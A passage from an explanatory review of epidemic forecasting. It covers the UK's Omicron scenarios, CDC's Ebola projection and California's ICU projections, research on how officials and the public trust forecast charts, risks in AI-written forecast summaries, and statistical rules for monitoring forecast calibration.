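According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that Johnson's indecision over tougher restrictions in the autumn let the virus keep spreading and ultimately led to the second lockdown. The Inquiry doesn't conclude that this lockdown was a mistake. Ministers can therefore use a misleading chart to defend a decision that was right, or even overdue.

### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, infections with the new Omicron variant were doubling about every two days in the UK. England had just adopted mild restrictions called Plan B, which included masks in many indoor places and advice to work from home. Ministers had to decide whether to tighten the restrictions before Christmas.

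SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) summarises scenarios from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the University of Warwick. The stricter options were equivalent to two steps in the previous spring's reopening plan, and Step 1 was the more restrictive of the two.

| Measures in England | Peak hospital admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
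| Plan B only | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 2 | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 1 | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

England kept Plan B and added no further measures. Daily admissions peaked at just over 2,000 and daily deaths at fewer than 300, both below the lowest projections for that option.

The statement says that its scenarios are not forecasts or predictions, but it also contains a forecast that 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year were "highly likely", which on the committee's scale means a chance of 80–90%. That forecast was about right, and a hospital manager could have used it to plan for New Year's Eve. Many readers, however, remembered only the figure of 6,000 deaths.

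The modellers could measure Omicron's growth quickly, but growth alone doesn't determine how high a wave will go. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, use a simple mechanistic model to show this. When the number of infected people peaks, the share of the population newly infected each day is:

S / [ρ(rρ + 1)] × [rρ − ln(rρ + 1)]

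Here r is the early growth rate per day, ρ is the average infectious period in days, and S is the share of people who could catch the virus at the start. With r = 0.4, ρ = 7 and S = 0.5, the result is 2.75%, or about 1.5 million infections a day in England. Admissions reach about 15,000 a day if 1% of infected people need hospital care, and about 3,000 if 0.2% do. Both numbers halve if only a quarter of the population could catch the virus at the start. The early rise in cases would look the same in all these situations.

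The modellers therefore had to guess how severe Omicron was. The LSHTM team assumed that it was as severe as the earlier Delta variant in someone with no immunity, while the Warwick team tried values from 10% to 100% of Delta's severity. Even at 20%, Warwick projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions a day without further measures, according to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021).

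LSHTM's assumption caused a public argument, and many people wrongly took it to mean that the average Omicron patient would be as ill as the average Delta patient. Omicron often infected people who had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, so even in LSHTM's model the share of infected people who needed hospital care was lower than for Delta, by about half in younger age groups. On 22 December, in *Omicron scenarios*, Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) tried to clear up what they called "substantial confusion" about this.

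The journalist Fraser Nelson, in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*, raises the possibility that some people knew SAGE was discarding South African evidence that Omicron was mild. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told him that the committee had made sure the people it spoke to understood the scenarios. The charge that the modellers ignored mildness is overstated, because the table of 15 December drew on Warwick model runs in which Omicron had 20% to 50% of Delta's severity. However, the table doesn't state those percentages, so the public couldn't see how much mildness it allowed for. The strongest South African estimate, that Omicron carried about 20% of Delta's risk of hospital admission, reached SAGE on 23 December, three days after the cabinet met.

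The committee made one judgement that looks poor in hindsight. On 15 December it wrote that, without further measures, even a marked reduction in severity was unlikely to offset Omicron's faster spread. On its scale, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, so a single surprise doesn't prove the judgement was badly calibrated.

The other big unknown was how people would respond to the news. Neither team tried to predict this, and both said so. Keeling and Dyson, who ran the Warwick model, later estimated that people became substantially more cautious during December. They conclude that some of Warwick's scenarios captured the real peak while others greatly overestimated it, largely because of what each assumed about behaviour. Their account is fair, but the scenarios were still a poor guide to action. On 16 December Warwick's projections ranged from 1,500 to 25,000 admissions a day, which would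 have included almost any outcome.

The summary also narrowed the range of projections by leaving out the low end. LSHTM's most optimistic scenario without extra measures, dated 11 December, had a peak of 1,500 to 3,700 admissions a day, a range that includes the actual peak, but the committee's table starts at 3,000. By then there was reason for more pessimism, since Omicron was growing faster than LSHTM had assumed. Still, an official who read only the table would not have known that any modeller had projected such a low peak.

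The committee's chairs wrote in their statement of 19 December that nobody could assign probabilities to the scenarios, that ministers shouldn't rely on the precise numbers, and that waiting over Christmas might not bring better evidence. The government published this statement on 23 December, five days after the figure of 6,000 deaths became public.

The cost-loss rule can't be applied without probabilities. The chairs suggested asking instead whether hospitals could cope under each scenario, and what would be lost by acting early or late. A short, strict intervention would have reduced total admissions by only a little over 10%, because many of the infections it prevented while in force would have happened after it ended. Its main benefit would have been to spread admissions out and allow more time for booster vaccinations.

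The alarming scenarios did not clearly mislead policy in England, because the cabinet saw them and decided against new restrictions. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had access to much the same evidence and tightened their rules after Christmas. The scenarios may also have made people more cautious and so helped to prevent the outcomes they described.

Australia's forecasts for the same variant were more clearly wrong. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that the official ensemble consistently predicted that the peaks of January 2022 would come about two weeks later than they did. The timing mattered because so many workers were ill that food supplies were disrupted. The paper attributes the error partly to mechanistic models that did not account for weaker vaccine protection, changes in testing, or reduced mixing in the school holidays.

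### CDC's Ebola projection

In September 2014, the CDC used a mechanistic model to project that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no additional interventions or changes in behaviour, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The two countries reported about 25,000 cases in the whole epidemic.

This projection was very inaccurate as a forecast. But the report also described a second scenario, in which the epidemic would be almost over by the same date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a low risk of transmission. When the figures came out, CDC's director, Tom Frieden, said he did not expect the worst case because the response was already growing.

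Some people credit the high figure with prompting that response. This is hard to establish because President Obama announced a large military deployment to Liberia on 16 September, a week before CDC published the report, though officials may have seen the results in advance. Critics point out that cases in Liberia were falling before most of the new American-built treatment units opened, and that some of those units treated few patients or none. Communities had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, while the high scenario assumed they would not.

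CDC's projection may have both brought help sooner and led donors to build more treatment units than Liberia needed. Its value for planning depends on how likely the no-change assumption was, and CDC gave no probability for it.

### California's undisclosed projections

California is unusual because a written rule connected its projections to a decision. From December 2020, the state ordered people to stay at home in any region with less than 15% of its intensive-care beds available. The order could end in a region once the state projected that at least 15% of those beds would be available four weeks later.

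In January 2021 AP reported that California officials would not release the data behind their projections of intensive-care capacity, saying the data were complex and might mislead the public. On 25 January the state lifted its remaining stay-at-home orders. It still put Southern California's available intensive-care capacity at zero, but projected that about a third of the region's intensive-care beds would be free within four weeks. It released some of the figures the same day.

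The projection correctly showed the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care falling, and it did fall steeply in February. This doesn't prove the method was sound, since infections were already declining and a simple extrapolation might have done as well. Restaurant owners and county health officers had to plan around a number they could not reproduce. If the projection had been wrong, nobody outside the state government could have found the mistake in time. Officials were reasonably worried about confusing people, but they could have addressed this by publishing the data with an explanation.

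### The cost of ignoring a correct warning

These cases could persuade officials to wait for certainty, which can be the most harmful mistake. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the UK should have locked down a week earlier in March 2020. According to modelling, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. That figure is itself a scenario projection, and no observation can confirm it. It assumes, for instance, that people would have followed the rules as closely a week earlier, when fewer of them knew someone who was ill. But there is little doubt that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths, because infections were growing fast.

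The modellers caused part of that delay. John Edmunds of LSHTM told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March because its members weren't sure such measures were politically acceptable. Hallett therefore wants governments to tell their advisers their goals, and advisers to provide a range of options.

Waiting to act is especially harmful when infections are growing fast. If infections double every two days and, as in Austin earlier in the pandemic, take 11 or 12 days to lead to admissions, daily infections can grow about 50-fold before the earliest appear in hospital figures. This is why SPI-M-O warned in December 2021 that measures taken only after a noticeable rise in admissions would probably come too late to lower the peak by much.

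The mild outcome of the Omicron wave is weak evidence that ignoring the warning was wise. Omicron still contributed to more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, according to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a local blog post that reproduces findings from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The Inquiry judges that the result would have been disastrous if the variant had been as severe as earlier ones. However, further restrictions would have harmed businesses, schooling and family life.

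Governments sometimes acted well on a warning. In 2021, all four UK governments followed scientific advice to delay lifting restrictions when the Delta variant arrived, which gave the vaccination programme more time. Successes like this attract less attention than failures, so a list of famous cases makes modelling look less useful than it is.

### What carries over to machine learning

None of the models whose methods are public in these cases used machine learning, and neither did Google Flu Trends. The closest example is the US case forecasts that the CDC stopped publishing in December 2021, which included some machine-learning models among many others. Few governments were basing major decisions on machine learning at the time, so the shortage of examples doesn't show that it is safer.

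IHME's curve fit best illustrates how a machine-learning model might mislead. It was fitted to epidemics in a few places that had already been through one, then applied to places where people behaved differently. A machine-learning model trained on two or three flu seasons can make the same mistake, as many did when they predicted the decline of the 2024–25 season far too early.

The error in India's supermodel would be harder to spot in a machine-learning model. The supermodel gave an explicit estimate of undetected infections, so outsiders could compare it with an antibody survey and see that it was about twice as high. A model that learns only from past admissions also depends on how many people are immune, but that assumption is implicit in the training data. A reviewer has to test for it indirectly, for example by checking whether errors grow when a new variant appears.

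Machine learning could also create a new form of confusion between forecasts and scenarios. With a mechanistic model, modellers can at least try to answer a "what if" question by changing the contact rate and running the equations again. They usually can't do this with a machine-learning forecast. Suppose that cities in the training data closed their bars only when admissions were about to soar. The model learns that closures come before high admissions, so if an official changes the input to "bars closed" to see what would happen, it may predict more patients. That forecast could be accurate, since a closure is a sign that the city is in trouble, but it would be backwards as advice about whether to close the bars, because it would suggest that closing them increases admissions.

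## Why people trust forecasts too much or too little, and how to present them

Clearer labels would have prevented some of the misreadings in these cases, but officials can also over-trust or dismiss a forecast they understand. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have studied health officials making decisions with epidemic forecasts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of other settings, such as teacher evaluation and policing, or of members of the public looking at COVID-19 charts.

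### Following the computer, or following a hunch

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a hospital manager might keep a ward shut because a forecasting model predicts a quiet week, even though the emergency department is filling with flu patients.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. If participants had automation bias, they would have followed the algorithm more often than the expert, but they didn't in the first experiment or in a second one that repeated the test.

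The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already believe.

They later repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to detect childcare-benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to the problem.

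These experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert. Participants could have trusted both too much, so the results don't show that people resist bad advice.

The study *‘Just like I thought’* also found that people preferred advice that agreed with them. Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust.

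If health officials behave the same way, a forecast will influence them least when it contradicts their expectations, which is when it could be most useful. A director who expects a mild winter would accept a forecast that agrees and look for faults in one that predicts a surge. This habit also offers some protection, because an experienced official may correctly reject a faulty forecast. However, nobody can tell from the official's confidence alone whether the rejection is justified.

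### How charts affect trust

People tend to trust simple charts. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with 1,299 US residents. In the first, 200 people each looked at 16 charts of forecast COVID-19 deaths in November 2021. One chart showed only a median line, one added a shaded 95% interval, and the others showed between two and 15 separate forecasts. Participants rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

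People trusted the chart with the interval most. They rated the single line about 10 points lower, and the charts with several forecasts another 8 to 25 points below that. Among the charts with several forecasts, trust rose with the number of forecasts up to about six to nine, then changed little.

Reported deaths then fell by 32%. People who looked at the single line or the 95% interval were less likely to predict a fall than people who looked at most of the other charts. They were also rarely unsure of the trend. In one group of 99 people in the second experiment, five were unsure when they saw the interval and six when they saw the single line, compared with 49 when they saw two forecasts.

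This evidence against simple charts is weaker than it first appears. If the median line showed deaths holding steady, someone who read it correctly would still have given the wrong answer, because the forecast itself was wrong. The final week also included Thanksgiving, when health departments often report late, so part of the reported fall in deaths may not have been real. Both experiments used forecasts from the same week, and the results might have been different if deaths had risen.

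The third experiment avoids these problems because it measured only trust. Each of 800 people saw the same shaded chart, but the shading was labelled as a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. The average trust ratings were 51, 53, 70 and 67. People seem to have read the labels as either "low" or "high". But if outcomes outside the interval are equally likely to fall above or below it, a hospital that prepares for the top of a 25% interval will run short more than one week in three, compared with one week in 40 for a 95% interval.

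Irrelevant details also affected the ratings. In the first experiment, grey lines scored about five points higher than coloured lines showing the same forecasts.

Whether a chart shows total or weekly deaths can change how worried people are. For *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (2022), Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues asked 1,200 Californians to rate their own and other people's risk before and after seeing one of 16 charts based on the same death data. Charts of total deaths so far made people feel more at risk, while charts of weekly deaths made little difference on average. A running total can never go down, so it looks alarming even when an epidemic is fading. The effects were small. The largest average change for any way of showing the forecast was about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale.

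An official shown several forecasts may rely on only one, and so lose the protection that an ensemble provides against one bad model. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, asked 500 people in each of two experiments to predict hypothetical events from two or four competing forecasts. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others chose the forecast they thought most likely and ignored the rest, and some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

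*Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) found that 48 of 57 public forecast charts showed uncertainty. But a University of Washington chart that had a shaded range in April 2020 no longer showed one by default in September. Showing a range also doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (2024) notes that both formal and social media sometimes misread the ranges on COVID-19 charts.

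### False precision, past success and decisions already made

A forecast of 298 admissions looks like a measurement, although 220 or 400 may also be quite possible according to the model. Rounding it to 300 removes some of the false precision, but readers may still focus on that one number.

For *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and policymakers from 13 countries and territories. During COVID-19, many modelling teams stopped showing a central estimate because officials concentrated on its exact value. Modellers in New Zealand instead drew 10 to 15 possible courses of the epidemic, chosen more or less at random from within the range, and said this worked well.

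In South Korea, by contrast, officials who saw several estimates during the Delta wave couldn't tell whether cases were rising or falling, so the modellers returned to a single best estimate for the Omicron wave. Very wide ranges also caused trouble. Advisers in New Zealand called them "crayon diagrams" because someone could have drawn them with a crayon.

The interviewees described what they found helpful, but the study didn't test whether anyone read the charts correctly. More than half of the interviewees were modellers, who may have overestimated how well their own charts worked. A central estimate inside a clearly marked range is probably a reasonable compromise, since it answers the South Korean question and still shows the uncertainty.

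A model's past success can also lead people to trust it too much, particularly if the record comes from quiet weeks. The FluSight ensemble's coverage fell sharply in late 2022, which showed that a track record is a good reason to trust a forecast only if the record includes conditions like the present ones.

People who have already made a decision have a further reason to trust a forecast that supports it. For example, a director who has cut the winter staffing budget and then sees four forecasts could avoid an awkward conversation with the board by choosing the lowest. Even without such pressure, people can be more inclined to trust forecasts that match their prior beliefs. In Padilla and colleagues' first two experiments on trust, about 17% of participants said they had used their background knowledge to judge the forecasts. One expected deaths to rise over the holidays and therefore distrusted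 every chart that showed them falling or staying the same.

In public debate, a leader may choose the most dramatic number to defend a policy, as when British ministers presented a worst-case scenario in support of a lockdown. Agreeing in advance on which forecast and what probability will trigger action makes this harder. It also helps if whoever writes the briefing has no stake in the earlier decision.

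### Why people dismiss good forecasts

Fast growth is hard to imagine, so an accurate forecast of it can look absurd. Suppose weekly admissions have gone from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Someone who continues the latest increase in a straight line will expect 10,000 in three weeks' time, but if admissions keep doubling, there will be 32,000.

*Health authorities' health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, a review of research, describes a study in which 1,980 people from 43 countries tended to underestimate future growth when they judged it from a graph. Showing them the earlier figures as plain numbers before the graph reduced the error. A briefing on a growing epidemic should therefore include a line with the last few weekly counts.

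Officials in Canada at first had trouble accepting forecast curves that ran off the top of the chart, and commentators told Hadley and colleagues that this had damaged the modellers' credibility. Confidence grew as later data confirmed the forecasts, but officials may not have time to wait for such confirmation in a new epidemic.

Forecasters may be tempted to overstate their certainty to win trust. Kreps and Kriner tested the effects in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans (*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, 2020). Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections raised support in the short term, but when the projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. Emphasising uncertainty could also reduce trust in some contexts.

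The experiments measured public attitudes in 2020, when political argument about the virus was fierce, and health officials may react differently. Still, an agency that issues weekly forecasts will sometimes be wrong, so it has more to lose by overstating its certainty than someone who makes a single prediction.

Explaining in advance why estimates change may reduce people's frustration when they do. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of news and social media on the island of Ireland, found that inconsistent statements by scientists caused immediate frustration. Many articles tempered this frustration by explaining that scientific knowledge is always provisional.

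Showing uncertainty doesn't have to reduce trust. In one experiment with weather maps, summarised in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026), forecasts with prediction intervals led to better precautionary decisions than single-number forecasts, and people trusted them no less. The researchers measured trust by asking whether people would use the same type of forecast again. But people see how weather forecasts turn out every day, and few have as much experience with forecasts of hospital admissions.

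### What people who used forecasts say they need

The broadest recent evidence comes from a survey that Christen and colleagues published in June 2026. They enrolled 143 people from 46 countries, 105 of whom reported being involved in national or local discussions of COVID-19 policy. They also interviewed 13 people and analysed 11 of the interviews. They asked respondents what had given them confidence in a forecast and what had made forecasts hard to use.

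| Income level of country | Said explicit uncertainty gave them confidence | Did not understand the methods themselves | Said colleagues did not understand the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 of 25 | 3% | 15% |
| Upper-middle | 10 of 12 | 0% | Not among the top barriers |
| Lower-middle | 12 of 35 | 26% | 22% |
| Low | 3 of 13 | 21% | 32% |

The figures for colleagues come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives 47% for low- and lower-middle-income countries together, which doesn't match the table.

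The survey does not show that officials in poorer countries want forecasters to hide uncertainty. It asked people to remember what had helped them several years earlier, and only 13 people from low-income countries answered this question. They were also less likely than respondents from rich countries to choose other reasons for confidence, such as direct contact with modellers, so part of the gap may come from their choosing fewer answers in general. The interviews suggest that people in lower-income countries relied more on whether they knew and respected the source, which may also explain the gap.

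Knowing the modellers' earlier work was the most common reason for confidence in three of the four income groups, and the third most common in the other. Trusting familiar modellers is sensible when an official can't check the method, but a respected modeller can still be wrong. The experiment with interval labels also suggests that being confident in a forecast doesn't always mean understanding it.

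Several interviewees said they usually faced yes-or-no choices, such as whether to order more tests or approve a vaccine purchase. They had little use for a detailed estimate unless someone told them which choice it supported. Respondents in every income group wanted short policy briefs and graphs more often than they received them, but received scientific papers more often than they wanted them. Interactive dashboards were common, but fewer people preferred them than received them, and some interviewees lacked the time or digital skills to use one.

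### One forecast, presented badly and well

Suppose a group of hospitals admitted 200 flu patients last week and can take 360 a week with the beds it has open. A model forecasts admissions for the week ending 23 January, and an analyst sends this message to the director:

"The AI model predicts 298 flu admissions in the week ending 23 January."

The director compares 298 with 360, concludes that there is room to spare and keeps the surge ward shut. The same forecast could have led to the opposite decision if the analyst had sent this:

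| Part of the message | Wording |
|---|---|
| Chance of crossing the threshold | There is about a 25% chance of more than 360 flu admissions in the week ending 23 January, which is more than our open beds can take. |
| Range | We expect between 210 and 430 admissions, with a middle estimate of about 300. There is a 10% chance of more than 430. |
| Recent record | Of our last 20 forecasts this far ahead, 14 ranges contained the outcome, when about 16 should have. Five outcomes were above the range and one was below, so the true risk may be higher than 25%. |
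| What would change the assessment | We will raise the estimate if admissions next week exceed 280 and lower it if they are below 210. Two of our nine hospitals have not yet sent complete figures for last week. |

If the director has agreed to open the ward whenever the risk of a surge is above 20%, the ward should now open. The director couldn't have told this from the single forecast of 298, because the risk of exceeding 360 could be almost anything, depending on how uncertain the forecast is.

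The chance of crossing the threshold comes first because it bears most directly on the decision. It shouldn't be reduced to "surge" or "no surge", since a 2% risk and a 19% risk would then produce the same message. The director might want to warn staff at 19% even if the ward stays shut.

The message gives a 10% chance of more than 430 admissions instead of calling the range an 80% interval. The third experiment on trust showed that people pay too little attention to interval labels, and the top of the range matters most here. Even simple percentages confuse some readers. Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which about 18% of college-educated people couldn't identify which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the largest risk. The analyst could add a plain sentence saying that the risk is above the level at which the hospitals had agreed to act.

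Showing the recent record discourages the director from trusting the model just because of its reputation. Twenty forecasts can't prove that the ranges are too narrow, but five outcomes fell above the range when two were expected, which is a good reason for caution. The last part of the message prepares the director for a revision, so a new estimate next week will look less like a mistake.

Charts can show much of this information. Hadley and colleagues report that several teams drew a horizontal line at the number of intensive-care beds, and that Australian modellers added a table giving the probability of exceeding it. Canadian and British teams showed recent, still incomplete data in grey. Interviewees advised keeping the same format every week, because officials learn to read a familiar chart. They valued numbers and messages that a non-modeller could repeat accurately, since an adviser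 often has to explain the forecast to a minister.

Agencies should test their own charts, because people often prefer charts they misread. *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* (Hadley, Holliman and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring how quickly users understand a chart and how accurately they remember it, as well as asking for their opinions. It also warns that a clear chart can still fail if its measures are irrelevant to the decision or the result conflicts with what the user believes.

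An agency could run such a test with old forecasts. It would give half its managers the single number and the other half the full message, then ask each manager to estimate the chance of exceeding capacity and say whether they would open the ward. This would take an afternoon and provide the missing evidence from health officials.

### Summaries written by AI

Analysts can now ask a language model to turn a forecast into a briefing. Christen and colleagues suggest that this could help officials who have little time or modelling expertise, though they didn't test it. A fluent summary can also change what the forecast means, as in these invented examples:

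| Original | Faulty summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 25% chance of more than 360 admissions. | Admissions are expected to stay below 360. | A serious risk has disappeared. |
| Last week's count was 200, with two hospitals still to report. | Admissions have levelled off at 200. | An incomplete count has become a trend. |
| If schools close, admissions will peak at about 300. | Admissions will peak at about 300. | A scenario has become a forecast. |
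| Admissions are rising in the north. | A new variant is driving admissions up in the north. | The model has invented a cause. |

People make similar mistakes, as in the news report that gave the wrong range for Thanksgiving week. But an automated system could repeat the same mistake in every state's summary on the same morning, and its confident prose gives readers no reason to check.

Researchers at ITMO University in St Petersburg and Russia's Smorodintsev influenza institute have built a prototype that checks its own reports, according to CNews' *В ИТМО разработали ИИ-систему для оперативного мониторинга заболеваемости гриппом и ОРВИ*. It works in four steps:

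1. Mathematical models calculate the forecast and its uncertainty.
2. An AI agent called the annotator writes an interpretation of the results.
3. A second agent, the editor, makes the text clearer without changing any numbers, dates or comparisons.
4. A third agent, the evaluator, compares every statement with the data and calculations. Ordinary software performs some of these checks, and a separate language model performs the rest.

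Doing the calculations outside the language model is a sound design, because software can reliably detect when a report gives 340 instead of the forecast 430. It is harder to judge whether "a moderate rise" is a fair description, and a language model that checks the phrase may make the same mistake as the one that wrote it.

Checking whether each statement is true also can't catch omissions. "The middle estimate is 300 admissions" and "the hospitals can take 360" are both true, but a summary with only those two sentences would mislead the director as badly as the single number did. A better check would start from a list of facts that every summary must contain, such as the chance of crossing the threshold and the date of the latest data.

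The evaluator compares the text with the calculations, so it can't detect errors in the calculations themselves. This matters because an epidemiologist can also adjust the forecast in ordinary language, for example by saying that the peak should be higher. The system converts the comment into changes to the model's parameters, which other people can inspect. Experts sometimes know things that aren't in the data, but they can also use this feature to make the forecast agree with what they already believe, and the resulting report would pass every check. Saving the original forecast and printing it beside the adjusted one would show readers how much the expert had changed it.

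The influenza institute has tried out the modules that produce weekly forecasts, and their regular forecasts are already online. Its specialists have not yet evaluated the AI-written reports. Vasily Leonenko, who created the system, told CNews that epidemiologists trust a model more when they can correct it, and that the checks make it possible to detect invented statements. CNews gives no figures for how many errors the evaluator catches or misses.

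Until such figures exist, an agency should have someone compare each AI-written summary with the forecast before sending out the summary. The reviewer should write down the main risk and the range from the forecast before reading the summary, because omissions can be hard to notice in a well-written summary.

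## How to monitor a forecast in use and when to stop using it

A model that forecast well last winter can fail this winter, because the virus, the data or the model itself may have changed. An agency needs to keep checking a model for as long as it uses the forecasts, and to decide in advance what would make it stop using them.

### A routine for the season

1. Run the model for a season without acting on its forecasts.
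2. Save each forecast on the day it arrives, with the version of the data behind it.
3. Score the forecasts against the baseline model every week.
4. Log every change to the model and every human adjustment to a forecast.
5. Name a fallback before the season starts.

During the trial, staff write down what they would have done with each forecast, so the agency can later count good and bad decisions as well as forecast errors. The trial should include a steep rise and a fall, since forecasts usually fail in those weeks. If the model is good, the agency will have lost a season's benefit by waiting. It can reduce that loss by using the forecasts early for things that are easy to correct, such as a weekly bulletin.

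A trial can also test claims about new tools. In October 2026, CDC launched a local forecasting site. The agency said the site identifies state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). The news report doesn't give the number of false peaks. Any method can call peaks earlier by calling more of them, so a log should record the date of every call by the old and new methods, right or wrong.

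Agencies need to save the data that forecasters had at the time, because official figures keep changing. Early reports put US flu admissions at 33,301 for the week ending 27 December 2025 and nearly 40,000 for the week after. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), published nine months later, puts the peak in the earlier week, at more than 40,000. Revisions had apparently raised that week's count by at least a fifth and moved the peak a week earlier. A reviewer with only the final figures might blame forecasters for missing a decline that wasn't yet visible in their data.

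Such changes are common. Delphi's *Overall takeaways* covers 1,336 weekly flu counts from states and territories in 2024–25, and only 17% of them never changed. Arizona's entire history fell by half at one point and later returned to its earlier level. Without a saved copy of the halved data, nobody could have explained a strange forecast made from it.

Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) is an example of weekly scoring. For each COVID-19 model, it plots the average weighted interval score (WIS) over the latest eight weeks, the score relative to the baseline, and the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals. It also has a section on the states whose recent counts are most likely to need correction.

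Comparing the model with the baseline over the same weeks helps distinguish a bad model from a difficult period. Delphi found that flu models did about twice as badly around the peak of the 2024–25 season as before or after it. If the model and the baseline both do badly, the epidemic has probably become harder to predict, but if only the model does, something is probably wrong with it.

Averaging over a season can hide errors that cancel out. A model that predicts too few admissions while they rise and too many while they fall may have almost no bias overall. For this reason, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends tracking the calibration of weather forecasts over time.

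An agency can use the log of model changes to tell which forecasts came from which version. Carnegie Mellon changed its COVID-19 entry three times between late November 2024 and 19 February 2025, according to Shemetov and Weber's timeline. An agency that restarted its count at each change would have had to wait until late April for ten weekly forecasts from one version. It could instead run the new version on the archived data for earlier weeks, and keep running the old version alongside it for a while.

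When someone adjusts a forecast, the agency should save the versions with and without the change and score both. Delphi kept a similar record when its staff replaced suspicious hospital counts in 2024–25. Of the 23 flu corrections in its table, eight brought the count closer to its final value and 15 moved it further away. Five of the 15 were for Washington, DC, over two weeks, so this is weak evidence about experts in general, but it is a good reason to check whether corrections help.

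The fallback must not depend on the data or model that has failed. The usual baseline carries the latest count forward, so it is little help when hospitals stop reporting. Delphi built a spare model that used other data to predict admissions, in case hospital data didn't arrive in time for the start of the season. If the agency's own model fails, the hub ensemble is a reasonable replacement. The FluSight ensemble ranked seventh of 39 models in 2025–26 and was one of 12 that consistently beat the baseline in all jurisdictions. An agency also needs a fallback for weeks when no forecast arrives. CDC excluded ten contributors to that season's ensemble from its evaluation because they had submitted less than 75% of the forecasts.

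### An alarm rule and its mistakes

Suppose an agency reviews a model if its 95% intervals miss three or more outcomes in ten weeks. If the model is calibrated and the weeks are independent, the chance of exactly k misses is:

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10 − k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k weeks from ten. The chances of zero, one and two misses add up to about 98.8%, so the chance of three or more is about 1.2%. Across 52 jurisdictions, the agency should expect about 0.6 false alarms.

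The rule is much worse at detecting bad models. A model with 80% true coverage misses four times as often as it should but triggers the alarm only 32% of the time. Ten weeks is a very small sample, and *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) shows that even a perfectly calibrated model's coverage varies widely over ten forecasts. Ten weeks without an alarm are therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

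Other rules make different trade-offs:

| Misses that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm with a calibrated model | Expected false alarms in 52 jurisdictions | Chance of catching a model with 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more in 5 weeks | 2.3% | 1.2 | 26% |
| 2 or more in 10 weeks | 8.6% | 4.5 | 62% |
| 3 or more in 10 weeks | 1.2% | 0.6 | 32% |
| 4 or more in 10 weeks | 0.1% | 0.05 | 12% |
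| 4 or more in 20 weeks | 1.6% | 0.8 | 59% |

Reviewing a model after two misses in ten weeks instead of three nearly doubles the chance of catching the bad model, but it produces more than seven times as many false alarms. The five-week rule is faster, but it produces twice as many false alarms as the three-in-ten rule and is less likely to catch the bad model. Waiting 20 weeks works better, but by then most of the flu season is over.

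The table assumes that the agency checks once. If it checks the latest ten weeks every week of a 26-week season, a calibrated model has a 5.4% chance of triggering the three-in-ten rule at least once, or about 2.8 false alarms across 52 jurisdictions. The chance of detecting the model with 80% coverage also rises, to about 75%.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, point out that the usual statistical tests are valid only if the evaluator fixes the period in advance. They propose e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid however often the evaluator looks. A simple version works like a bet against the model:

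1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each miss, multiply the score by 4, because a miss is four times as likely with 80% coverage as with 95%.
3. After each outcome inside the interval, multiply it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.
4. Review the model if the score reaches 20.

If the model is calibrated, the chance that its score ever reaches the alarm threshold of 20 is at most 1 in 20. Three misses in the first three weeks raise the score to 64, which triggers the alarm in week three. After three misses and seven hits, the score is about 19, just below the threshold.

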